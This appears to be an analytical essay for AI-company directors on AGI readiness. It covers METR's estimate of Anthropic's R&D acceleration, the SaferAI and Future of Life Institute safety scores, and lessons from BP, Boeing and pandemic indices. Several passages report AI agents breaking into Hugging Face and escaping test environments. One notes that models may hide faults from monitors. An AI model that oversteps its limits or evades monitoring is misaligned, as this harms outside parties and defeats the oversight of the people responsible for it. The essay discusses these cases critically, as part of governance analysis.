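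Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of researchers' work and to the square root of computing power for experiments. To triple the rate without more computing power, researchers have to do 3² = 9 times as much work. Improvements also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that researchers' work may now have to speed up about tenfold.

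Cotra stresses that this result is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If the exponent for researchers' work were 0.7 instead of 0.5 and the rest of the model stayed the same, researchers would need to do only about 4.8 times as much work to triple the rate. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, which could put the company well past the threshold or barely at it.

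### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on training, computing power and staffing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

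METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models the calculation includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump in capability and no lasting change in pace, but that its internal models rule this out. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Other choices of method gave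 results between 1.1 and 2.9.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because a model can get much better at tasks with clear answers without getting much better at deciding which experiments are worth running.

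METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed the company to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the current acceleration.

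Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors move faster, which could make the world less safe. METR also kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. But the benchmark data alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold, since the confidence interval runs from well below 2 to well above it. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the judgement of a few people at METR.

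### What the August report left out

METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

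METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought that the public version, which said "less than two", understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was literally true, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and a reader who saw only "less than two" could reasonably have imagined 1.3.

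METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, the last day the report covered, was low. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

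If Anthropic followed its policy, its board and the Trust received the private report, and at least 200 employees could read it in full. The directors should therefore have known more than the public did. A scorecard that only marked the threshold "not met" could still have misled them. One that showed 1.97, the range of uncertainty and the figure from the previous report would have shown them how close the company was to the threshold.

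### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings three days later.

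On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, which it did not think had met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

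It is unclear how much METR influenced the decision. Anthropic changed its filing before METR published, but METR had been working inside the company since August. Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 in a later system card, according to Mowshowitz. METR clearly corrected what the public knew about August, but it may only have hastened a conclusion the company was already approaching.

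Basing a decision on expectations is more cautious than waiting for results, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the forecasts, which are among the evidence it could not publish. If Anthropic later decides it no longer expects a doubling, outsiders will have no published forecast to compare with what happened.

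Four days before Anthropic's verdict appeared, Cotra concluded from the published findings that the company had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic reached the same conclusion, but based it on progress still to come rather than the past progress she had relied on.

### What Anthropic now has to do

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Under the policy, the company plans to:

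- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together;
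- report on its progress, with review by at least one outside expert.

These plans are substantial, but the policy sets no deadlines for them. Some come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". A board would need a date and a measure for each plan. The number of serious flaws each group finds could be the measure for the bug bounty comparison.

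Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at this threshold are much more demanding. They include a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe, controls on the company's chief executive, and security at about level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale for protection against model theft. Anthropic has to discuss in its risk reports whether it meets these standards, but has not promised to meet them.

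The duty to delay could apply if Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses the threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he reported that the company expects AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it has such a lead. Anthropic told investors in the S-1 that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

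The rule on outside review also has a gap. The detailed rules require a review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold as a company, but maintained that its newest model had not. It could therefore argue that its next report, due by mid-February 2027, does not need an outside review, even though its summary of plans includes one. The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review, which Anthropic would then have to carry out, although the review could be private.

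## How SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute score the developers

Most of the public evidence about readiness at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves, but two nonprofits also grade them and their competitors. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve published safety frameworks and gave the best one, Anthropic's, 34%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their conduct as well as their promises, and Anthropic again came top, with a C+. Both results are averages, so a director who saw only the overall score could miss a very poor result on something important.

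### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. The last column shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had published.

| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median | All best practices combined |
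|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A risk tolerance, with thresholds for risks and controls | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits the process | 20% | 75% |
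| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

On each criterion, a framework could receive 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Firm promises scored higher than vague ones. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked that it was consistent across companies. The researchers published their reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored well above G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, came last with 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. This gave G42 an advantage over the other companies, though it may still have deserved third place.

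The 54% figure is probably the study's most useful result for a director. At least one AI developer has already published each practice counted in it, so managers would find it harder to dismiss as unrealistic for a young industry than the standards of a nuclear plant. The figure is three times the median, and no company came close to it.

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow much of the governance they lack from banks and airlines, which have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Risk analysis may be harder to improve because nobody has worked out good methods for AI. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on expressing their risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so none could learn this from another.

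### Boards, risk officers and auditors

Most of the frameworks contained little about the people who might tell a chief executive to stop.

| | Highest scores | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10% | 0% |

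Anthropic lost marks for having no board risk committee but received 75% on a separate criterion for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside the board. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's risk officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes decisions or challenges them, and it is hard for one person to do both well.

OpenAI's 90% needs careful interpretation, because the company's framework lets a board committee review decisions but directors have to ask for the information they want. SaferAI gave OpenAI 75% for reporting risk data to senior managers and the board, the same as Anthropic and well above Magic's 10%, although OpenAI does not promise to send its reports to directors. A director at OpenAI could wrongly conclude from these two high scores that the board was sure to hear bad news.

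Each of these items also has little effect on the total. The board committee counts for half of the oversight score, oversight for a fifth of governance, and governance for a quarter of the total, so the committee makes up 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the total. If Cohere set up a committee as good as OpenAI's, its overall score would rise from 8% to only about 10%.

These results are somewhat dated because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so a board should use the study to understand the method and the newer ratings to compare companies.

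### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five completed.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Not every expert graded every domain. The Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give most weight to a company's strategy and another to its research. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It uses the American grading scale, in which an A is worth 4.0,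 a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F |
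| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety is the domain closest to AGI readiness because it covers how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which scored higher than the others mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers. The D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI therefore reflects their papers and grants as well as their plans, and a grade for their plans alone might have been lower.

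Some of the reviewers' written findings are more useful than the grades. No company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship models in the index. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only one to disclose how outside testing related to internal deployment, saying this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

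The Institute ranked OpenAI first in the risk assessment domain. The same month the index came out, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Its grade did not reflect this, but the Institute addressed a related risk when it recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards.

### How a C+ can include a D+

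Anthropic's overall grade is easy to recalculate from its six domain grades.

| Domain | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The values add up to 15.3, and 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55. The published score is 2.66.

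Rounding explains the difference. The Institute averages the exact scores, but the letters in its table appear to be rounded down. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its letter is a C+. xAI's 0.65 is just below a D- (0.7), and its letter is an F. If domain scores are rounded the same way, a 2.6 in risk assessment would also appear as a C+, and anyone recalculating from the letter would use 2.3 instead. Anthropic's six letters would then fit any average from 2.55 to just under 2.90, a range that includes its published 2.66. For all nine companies, the average of the letters is below the published score, as rounding down would produce.

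The averaging matters far more than the rounding. If Anthropic's score for existential safety fell to zero, its overall score would drop by between 0.22 and 0.28, to about 2.4, because that domain is worth a sixth of the total. The company would still have a C+, so a board that followed only the overall grade would see no change after a complete failure in the domain most relevant to AGI.

Equal weights also let a company make up for a weak plan with good publicity. Anthropic's best grade is for information sharing, where the indicators include publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its models). Publishing them is good practice, but it doesn't make a powerful model easier to control.

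Reporting only each company's lowest grade would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F, which are also their grades for existential safety. Directors could no longer miss the problem, but they would lose most of the other information. For example, Meta scored four times as much as Mistral overall, but both would get an F. The lowest grade also wouldn't show that Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition.

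### Who can stop a launch at Google DeepMind?

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's framework 20% overall, slightly above the median, but only 12% for governance, where the median was 20%. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a C overall, with a C+ for risk assessment, Cs for current harms and safety frameworks, a D for existential safety, a C- for governance and a B- for information sharing. The Institute also could not determine which body at the company can halt a deployment independently of its executives, which a director would not learn from the grades alone.

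The reviewers' criticism of unclear authority appears under safety frameworks rather than governance. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named three councils: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced these names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and that the company's score fell. They add that a change in a public document may not reflect a change inside the company.

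Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a fuller account. It describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that reviews new models and approves their release. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

This account is compatible with the Institute's finding. A forum that approves releases can presumably reject one. But Google's description of the forum leaves out who sits on it and whether an executive can overrule it. If its members work for the executive who wants the launch, they may find it hard to say no. The AGI Futures Council usefully brings directors into the discussion, but it only makes recommendations, and its topics, such as international standards and scientific "moonshots", are much broader than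 whether a particular model is safe to release.

It matters who decides whether Google DeepMind launches a model, because the company's rules leave enough to judgement that two sensible people could apply them to the same test results and disagree. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) took effect in April. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability that people could misuse, the company can release it if it judges the residual risk acceptable, but the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk. The company also takes into account the risk from models that are already public, as OpenAI does, and the framework allows for "balancing safety with innovation".

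Version 3.1 improves on its predecessor by introducing Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds that can alert Google DeepMind to significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped its "medium" rating in 2025. Version 3.1 also has a section on governance, but the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The Institute collected evidence for more than six weeks after version 3.1 came out and still recommended that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

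An Alphabet director could settle much of this by asking management who decides if the safety staff want to stop a launch and the chief executive does not. OpenAI answers that question in its framework, which lets its leaders override their safety advisers. The Institute wants OpenAI to end that power.

### What the graders cannot see

Both groups depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor safety from poor transparency, and that it has to assume official statements are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it. A board would be unwise to leave theft protection out of its own scorecard, and it can order security tests to get the information it needs.

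SaferAI's study has a narrower base because it covers only what the frameworks promise. A company with a vague framework scores badly even if its private practices are good, and one with a detailed framework scores well even if it breaks its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its tests despite committing to share results. They also point out that a company earns marks under their criteria for having a process, even a poor one. For example, a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still earn marks for having one.

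This may help smaller developers. Companies outside the five that lead in capability got the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, for instance, matched OpenAI on board oversight. These companies may have better ideas about governance, but it is also easier for a company to promise that its board will make the final decision when it is unlikely to build a model that requires one.

Both groups have to make subjective judgements. SaferAI's researchers had to decide whether a passage "partially" addressed a criterion, worth 25%, or "moderately" addressed it, worth 50%. They published their reasons, so a company can challenge them. The Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose a C or that half chose a B and half a D, even though a board should ask very different questions in each case.

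The choice of reviewers and indicators also affects the result. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Endorsing that call shows a company's view on policy and has little to do with how openly it shares information.

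Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose users can build in the controls they need. The company has a point about some safeguards, because a developer can't monitor a model that customers run on their own computers. But this doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it was one of the companies that committed to publishing one, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six that had not done so.

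The two sets of scores are not fully independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although its own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI still put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Anthropic's scores also seem far apart, at 34% from SaferAI and a B- for safety frameworks from the Institute. This is partly because the Institute's reviewers assessed a later policy and partly because SaferAI's standard is unusually demanding.

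### Do public grades make companies safer?

Stelling and colleagues argue that public grades can still improve behaviour. If one company makes a commitment, its competitors can no longer claim that the commitment is impractical. Detailed scores show each company what to fix and help regulators and investors see which commitments are missing. A poor grade may also embarrass a company into improving, especially if it worries about hiring or its relations with regulators.

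The evidence they cite for that last effect is weak. Judging by their titles, none of the four works is about AI companies. Two are about how a company's social record affects recruitment, and one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian school students, presumably cited by mistake.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them took part this time, whereas there had been almost no interest at first. Tegmark has a stake in the index's success, and answering a survey is much easier than delaying a model. Still, companies have used the survey to disclose information they had not published. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, shared details of their whistleblowing policies.

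Other evidence suggests that the grades have limited influence. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not complete the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause while outside groups were grading them. The grades did not prevent these changes, though they may have made them harder to make.

Grades probably work best at encouraging easy changes, such as publishing a policy or appointing a risk officer. A company that expects to lose customers to a competitor is unlikely to hold back a model for a better grade. Its directors can still use the detailed findings to question managers. If a manager says that nobody in the industry has an internal auditor for AI risk, directors can ask why Microsoft's framework provides for one.

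### A readiness score for countries

Brundage distinguished a company's readiness for AGI from the world's. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, addresses part of the world's readiness by examining how prepared 24 countries are to deal with risks from advanced AI. It uses 22 indicators in six dimensions and public information up to 31 August. Two SaferAI researchers contributed to the report, and Yi Zeng, one of the report's leaders, is also on the Future of Life Institute's panel.

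Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in testing AI systems, checking compliance and holding developers accountable. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference warns against reading the results as a ranking of countries, and they do not measure any company's readiness. The finding on incidents gives a developer's board a reason not to rely on governments for warnings about other companies' accidents.

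## Safety ratings that events later tested at BP, Boeing and in pandemic planning

A readiness rating is partly a prediction of how well an organisation will cope when something goes badly wrong. No AI developer has yet had a catastrophe that tested its rating, so nobody knows whether a C+ from the Future of Life Institute predicts anything. SaferAI borrows its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but sensible criteria can still fail to predict disasters.

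Events have also tested how other fields assess safety and preparedness. BP took its low injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe until the one in Texas City exploded in 2005. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders claimed that the company's directors had received no regular reports on safety. The COVID-19 pandemic began within months of the publication of the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries by how prepared they were for a pandemic.

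### BP's injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower's level gauge measured only part of the bottom nine feet, and it showed a falling level while the tower overfilled. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

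BP's Texas City refinery had an injury rate a third of the industry average, and this was the safety measure BP watched most closely. The injury rate mostly reflects personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, and it depends on things like sound pipes and working alarms. A refinery can improve at one while getting worse at the other, because precautions such as wearing seat belts don't keep pipes from corroding.

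BP's own process safety figures were getting worse. It recorded 399 losses of containment (escapes of hazardous material from equipment) in 2002 and 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that the Texas City refinery closed fell from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said this share had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. For 2003–2004, cost accounted for half of the bonus and safety for a tenth, and the only safety measure was the injury rate.

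The safety plan of 15 March 2005 for BP's Texas City refinery warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors in a summary that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The explosion came six days later. BP's executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

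BP had made the same mistake before. In 2000, its complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents in two weeks. Before the Texas City explosion, BP already had a written investigation report that blamed the incidents partly on "incorrect assumptions about performance" based on the rate of accidents that kept people off work. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker, found the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City striking.

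### What reached BP's directors

Each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report. Staff at several higher levels combined it with reports from other sites, and a committee of the board received a summary for the whole company. The summary left out the figures for individual refineries, so the committee might not see that one site had a very bad year if the group's results were decent.

The two investigations differ on how much bad news reached the directors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the reports to executives and directors left out the three major accidents at Texas City in 2004. But the Baker panel quotes a report to the committee that mentions a fire at Texas City in early 2004 and attributes it to failings in process safety. Other reports to the committee discussed the danger of major releases and managers' plans to address it. The directors had evidently heard about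 the problem, at least in general terms.

The directors seem to have lacked follow-up. In the report for 2002, BP's managers promised to monitor overdue inspections and losses of containment. According to the Baker panel, no later report to the committee discussed the results for either. A director who kept the 2002 report and asked for the missing numbers would have learned that losses of containment had risen by half in two years.

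Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" safety audits and information about risks (Claims Journal, 2007). The evidence suggests that the directors did not get some of this information and failed to respond to some of what they did get.

### Could an AI developer make BP's mistake?

BP wrongly treated a count of frequent, small accidents as a measure of the risk of rare, large ones. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Harmful answers to customers are the easiest failures for them to count, but a company could halve them without making its own laboratories any safer. OpenAI came close to this in July 2026, when it ran agents in its research systems without the safeguards its products already had.

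AI developers face a harder problem than BP in one respect. BP already had a better indicator, the hundreds of leaks it recorded each year, but neglected it. Leaks are an obvious precursor of refinery fires, whereas nobody has established which small failures of AI systems come before a catastrophe. Agents that attack forbidden targets or escape test environments are reasonable candidates, because a serious loss of control would probably begin that way. But this is a guess about how a catastrophe would start, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against.

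Even a good indicator fails if people don't report the events it is supposed to count. Before the explosion, the same part of the Texas City refinery had eight serious releases of flammable material from its vent stack. Three never entered any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. The refinery's 2005 plan listed fear of the consequences as a reason people kept quiet.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can automatically record what their models do, rather than relying on employees who may be afraid to speak up. But a model, unlike a leaking pipe, may hide its faults, so a falling incident count could mean that the monitors were missing more incidents.

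### What Boeing's directors allegedly did not ask for

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board, after flight-control software repeatedly forced its nose down. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the case against them to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

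The shareholders relied heavily on Boeing's internal documents. They alleged that before the Lion Air crash, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and the full board did not discuss it regularly. Managers sent the directors occasional reports of mostly favourable or strategic information. No procedure required managers to tell the directors about safety problems, so the managers' concerns about the aircraft did not reach them. After the crash, according to the shareholders, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the 737 MAX was safe when they should have investigated.

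These are allegations, and no trial established what the directors had known or neglected. Zurn was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to take the shareholders' factual allegations as true and decide whether they were enough to support a lawsuit. She concluded that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims, but she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

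### Directors' duty to monitor safety

The duty that Zurn applied comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system that reports a central risk to them, or by knowingly ignoring warnings from a system they have. Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that Boeing's directors had no such system before the Lion Air crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes.

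Courts have paid particular attention to "mission critical" risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about an ice cream maker, that risk was food safety, and Vice Chancellor Zurn treated aircraft safety at Boeing the same way. Between the two decisions, courts applied the principle to a drug company's regulatory compliance and a car parts company's financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

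The duty of oversight is minimal, and directors who make an honest attempt at it but do it badly will usually escape liability. Zurn repeated the common description of oversight claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". These claims also tend to come too late to prevent the harm. The *Boeing* ruling is one of a series of cases that followed what Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) call a "corporate trauma" over product safety.

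Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that if the documents Boeing had produced contained nothing in the directors' favour on a point, no such evidence existed. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights this inference. Under it, a court could conclude that a board never discussed safety if the board kept no record of doing so.

Directors therefore have a legal reason to want a written scorecard, but they could satisfy a judge with one from which they learned very little. At Texas City, for example, staff had marked the safety review of some office trailers near the vent stack as complete without a significant analysis of the hazard, and all 15 people who died were in or around those trailers.

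### Would the duty help at an AI developer?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware corporations, and either would struggle to deny that safety is critical to its mission. But both boards already have a channel for safety information, which Boeing's board allegedly lacked. OpenAI has a board safety committee, although its directors may still have to ask for documents they don't know exist. Anthropic's policy requires the company to send its directors every risk report. Even Magic's promise of a quarterly coding score might be enough to show that a reporting system existed.

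The part of the duty about ignored warnings is probably more relevant to OpenAI's directors. Agents that break out of a test environment and into another company's systems are clearly a warning. If something similar but much worse happened later, a court could ask what the directors did after July 2026. They may have responded well, but OpenAI has not published what they did.

The courts may not do much to hold AI developers' directors to account. Most of the leading cases involve companies with detailed safety rules. AI developers have far fewer, so it is less clear what their directors must monitor. Shareholders who bring such suits act for the company, so any money recovered goes to the company and not to the people it harmed. A director worried only about liability would pay most attention to disasters that cost shareholders money.

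### An index of pandemic preparedness

The Global Health Security Index is the closest of these cases to an AI readiness score, because outsiders combine many indicators into one number. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition on 24 October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries, and the average was 40.2 out of 100. No country was fully prepared, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019).

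Researchers for the Global Health Security Index used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The questions were grouped into 34 indicators and six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the country's general risk environment. The United States ranked first with a score of 83.5, according to ContagionLive's *The Global Health Security Index*. It later recorded more than a million deaths from COVID-19 and did worse than many rich countries ranked below it.

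The GHS Index did contain a warning in its country profile *United States of America* (2021), which lists a score of only 33.5 for access to healthcare in 2019, against a global average of 55.2 in 2021. But the country scored 75.2 for its health system as a whole, because that score is a simple average of seven indicators and the United States got 100 on three of them. Even with a zero for access, it would have scored 70.4, more than twice the global average for health systems. The Future of Life Institute's index has the same weakness, since a company could fail completely on existential safety and keep its C+.

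### Did the index predict deaths?

Early studies suggested that higher preparedness scores did not predict fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was weak and positive (0.31), so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, another assessment of countries' health security, had a similar correlation with deaths (0.37).

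The two assessments agreed closely, however, with a correlation of 0.82. Agreement between raters may show only that they look for the same things, which is a reason for caution when two outside groups both rank Anthropic first.

Later researchers found two problems with the early comparisons. First, well-prepared countries are better at counting deaths. For example, if one country had 1,000 deaths per million and recorded 95% of them, while another had 1,500 and recorded 40%, their reported rates would be 950 and 600, and the first country would wrongly appear to have the higher death rate. Second, well-prepared countries tend to be rich and have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19.

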